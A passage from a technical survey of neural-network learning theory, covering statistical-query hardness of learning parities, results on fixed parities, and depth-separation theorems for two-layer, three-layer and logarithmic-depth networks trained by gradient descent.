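The part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has typical length $G/2^{n/2}$, whatever the network's depth or size. Estimating the gradient from $m$ random examples gives an error of order $G/\sqrt m$, which is larger than this part until $m$ is about $2^n$. For 30 bits, that is about a billion examples for a single step. In experiments with $10n$ hidden ReLU neurons, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that training did no better than guessing once $n$ reached about 30.

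Each example gives a linear equation mod 2 for the unknown subset $S$, so slightly more than $n$ examples usually determine $S$, and a computer can solve the equations quickly. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that one can even reconstruct the parity from the gradients at individual inputs. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out training on one example at a time, which works with specially designed networks and starting weights.

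Inner product mod 2 behaves similarly if it uses only an unknown subset of the positions. If two subsets differ in $k$ positions, their functions, written as signs, have correlation $2^{-k}$. The bound on the average squared signal becomes $G^2(3/4)^d$, which is weaker than for parity but still exponentially small. Malach and colleagues proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn this family even slightly better than guessing. Such an algorithm receives only averages over the data, accurate up to a small error, and no individual examples. Yet a depth-3 network with at most $2d+1$ neurons can compute any function in the family.

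They also found an exact criterion for a family of functions. An efficient statistical-query algorithm can beat guessing on every function in the family if and only if there is a single list of polynomially many features, chosen without seeing any labels, such that for each function some weighted sum of those features, with moderate weights, beats guessing.

### A single fixed parity

The argument about families does not apply to one known function, since an algorithm could return that function without looking at any data. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that ordinary training still fails on any fixed parity of enough bits, including the parity of all the input bits. The proof is for depth-2 ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights and Gaussian noise added at each training step, with success measured by the network's correlation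 with the parity.

In this setting the gradient depends on how strongly threshold gates correlate with the parity. For a gate with random Gaussian weights and no constant term, the average squared correlation with a parity of $k$ bits is below $6e^{-k/4}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-11}$ for $k = 100$. A gate with equal weights can have a correlation of order $1/\sqrt k$. The gradient is therefore large for some weights, but random initialization almost never produces them.

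The theorem's constants are loose. For a million steps, noise of variance 1 and $d+1$ hidden neurons, it applies to the full parity only for about 2,200 bits or more, where the final correlation is below $10^{-52}$. In the experiments with random parities, training already failed at about 30 bits. The theorem doesn't cover the fixed function $\mathrm{IP}_d$ at depth 3, because the trained networks in the theorem have depth 2.

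### Targets that a deeper network does learn

Some functions that are hard for depth-2 networks to approximate are learnable with one more layer. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) proves this for the indicator of a ball, which is 1 if $\|\mathbf{x}\| \le \lambda$ and 0 otherwise, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 2. The hidden layer's random weights stay fixed, and gradient descent trains only the output neuron, which clips its weighted sum to between 0 and 1. For nearly all inputs, a suitable weighted sum of the random neurons is at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside, so clipping it gives the right label.

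This learner reaches any mean squared error $\epsilon$ with polynomially many neurons, examples and steps. Under a heavy-tailed input distribution, depth-2 networks of less than exponential width have an error of at least order $d^{-4}$. Safran and Lee also consider inputs that are the sum of two random unit vectors, for which gradient descent on a depth-2 network needs time of roughly $(d\sqrt\epsilon)^{c/\sqrt\epsilon}$ to reach a small error $\epsilon$, for some constant $c$. This is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed $\epsilon$, but for $\epsilon = 1/d$ it grows faster than any polynomial. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves a lower bound of a similar form for other functions that three-layer networks can learn.

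The proof for the ball needs at least $12{,}000^4$ hidden neurons, about $2 \times 10^{16}$, although Safran and Lee did not try to reduce this number. Their hidden layer never changes, so the proof does not address how a hidden layer learns.

In *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023) trained both hidden layers to learn the cone $\max\{0, 1 - \|\mathbf{x}\|\}$, which has Lipschitz constant 1 and is hard for depth-2 networks at accuracy of order $d^{-6}$. The first layer starts with weight vectors in random directions, and the average of $\|\mathbf{w}\|[\langle\mathbf{w},\mathbf{x}\rangle]_+$ over all directions is a multiple of $\|\mathbf{x}\|$. The network therefore starts with nearly the right feature, and the second layer only has to learn a function of one variable. Gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps, with large gradients clipped, reaches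 any error $\epsilon$ in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$.

*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) reports experiments in which trained three-layer networks did better on hierarchical functions than the best possible shallow network.

### Counting examples instead of neurons

In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) allowed unlimited width and asked how many examples a learner needs. The learner balances the error on its examples against the sum of the squared weights. The target function applies a sawtooth with $3d$ cycles to $\sqrt d\,\langle\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}'\rangle$, where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ are random unit vectors.

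At depth 2, a learner with fewer than $2^{cd}$ examples, for some constant $c > 0$, has an expected squared error of at least 0.0001. A depth-2 network needs exponentially large weights to approximate the target, but it can fit $m$ examples exactly with weights whose sum of squares grows only slightly faster than linearly in $m$. Until $m$ is exponential in $d$, the learner therefore chooses a network with small weights that fits the examples but is wrong elsewhere. At depth 3, on the order of $d^{15}/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough for error $\epsilon$. For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is $10^{19}$ examples, ignoring constants. Parkinson and colleagues expect that far fewer would be enough.

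They also proved that, for targets on pairs of random unit vectors, polynomially many examples are enough at depth 3 whenever they are enough at depth 2. But both results assume that the learner finds the best trade-off between error and weights, and neither establishes that gradient descent would find it.

### A parity at the top of a staircase

In January 2026, *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) still listed optimization-based separations only between two and three layers. In July, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved one between constant and logarithmic depth. Their main example contains a parity of all the bits, together with simpler terms that lead up to it. For eight bits with values $\pm1$, it is

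$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(\frac{x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8}{2} + \frac{x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8}{\sqrt2} + x_1x_2\cdots x_8\right).$$

A product of $\pm1$ bits is a parity, and each of the three levels contributes a third of the function's average square.

The learner trains one layer at a time. The first layer tests products of two bits and keeps the four that correlate with the target. The next layer multiplies these in pairs, and so on. With 1,024 bits there are ten layers and $2^{1024}$ possible parities, but no layer has to test more than about 2.1 million products, and the weakest correlation the learner has to detect is about 0.014. Finding the full parity directly would be hopeless, but the learner can build it by multiplying two products from the previous layer.

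The matching lower bound is that constant-depth networks of polynomial width, with smooth activations and weight matrices of small spectral norm, have an $L_2$ error of at least $\tfrac14$ for large $d$. This is because such networks are close to polynomials of degree far below $\sqrt d$, while at least a third of the target's average square comes from products of $\sqrt d$ or more bits. The restriction on the weights is severe. With two hidden layers, the norms can be at most about $d^{1/4096}$, so even a norm of 2 is allowed only when $d$ exceeds $2^{4096}$.

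Without these restrictions, the function isn't hard for shallow networks. It is a weighted sum of parities, and a depth-2 ReLU network can compute each parity of $k$ bits with $k+1$ hidden neurons. For 1,024 bits, 11,263 hidden neurons are enough to compute the whole function exactly. The result therefore separates deep networks from shallow networks with small weights, and it doesn't conflict with the circuit barriers at depth 4 and above.

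### Benign and learnable functions

The Lipschitz condition for benign functions excludes the sawtooth and the fine fractal labels, on which gradient descent fails because the labels alternate too quickly. It doesn't exclude parities, which extend from bits to polynomial-time benign functions just as inner product does. On the small cubes at the corners, the parities written as signs are still uncorrelated, so the gradient's dependence on which parity is the target is still exponentially small. A depth-3 network with at most $3d+1$ neurons computes any of these extended parities on the cubes.

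The condition is also not necessary for learnability. The indicator of a ball, for example, is learnable even though it jumps at the boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. It jumps only once along any ray from the centre, and a small $L_2$ error allows mistakes near the jump.

Whether a simple function can beat guessing is often a better guide to whether training succeeds. In the staircase function with 1,024 bits, products of two bits account for a tenth of the function's average squared value, so the first layer has something to learn. But this test isn't reliable for a single function either. A small depth-2 network can compute the full parity exactly, yet gradient descent from random Gaussian weights doesn't find it.
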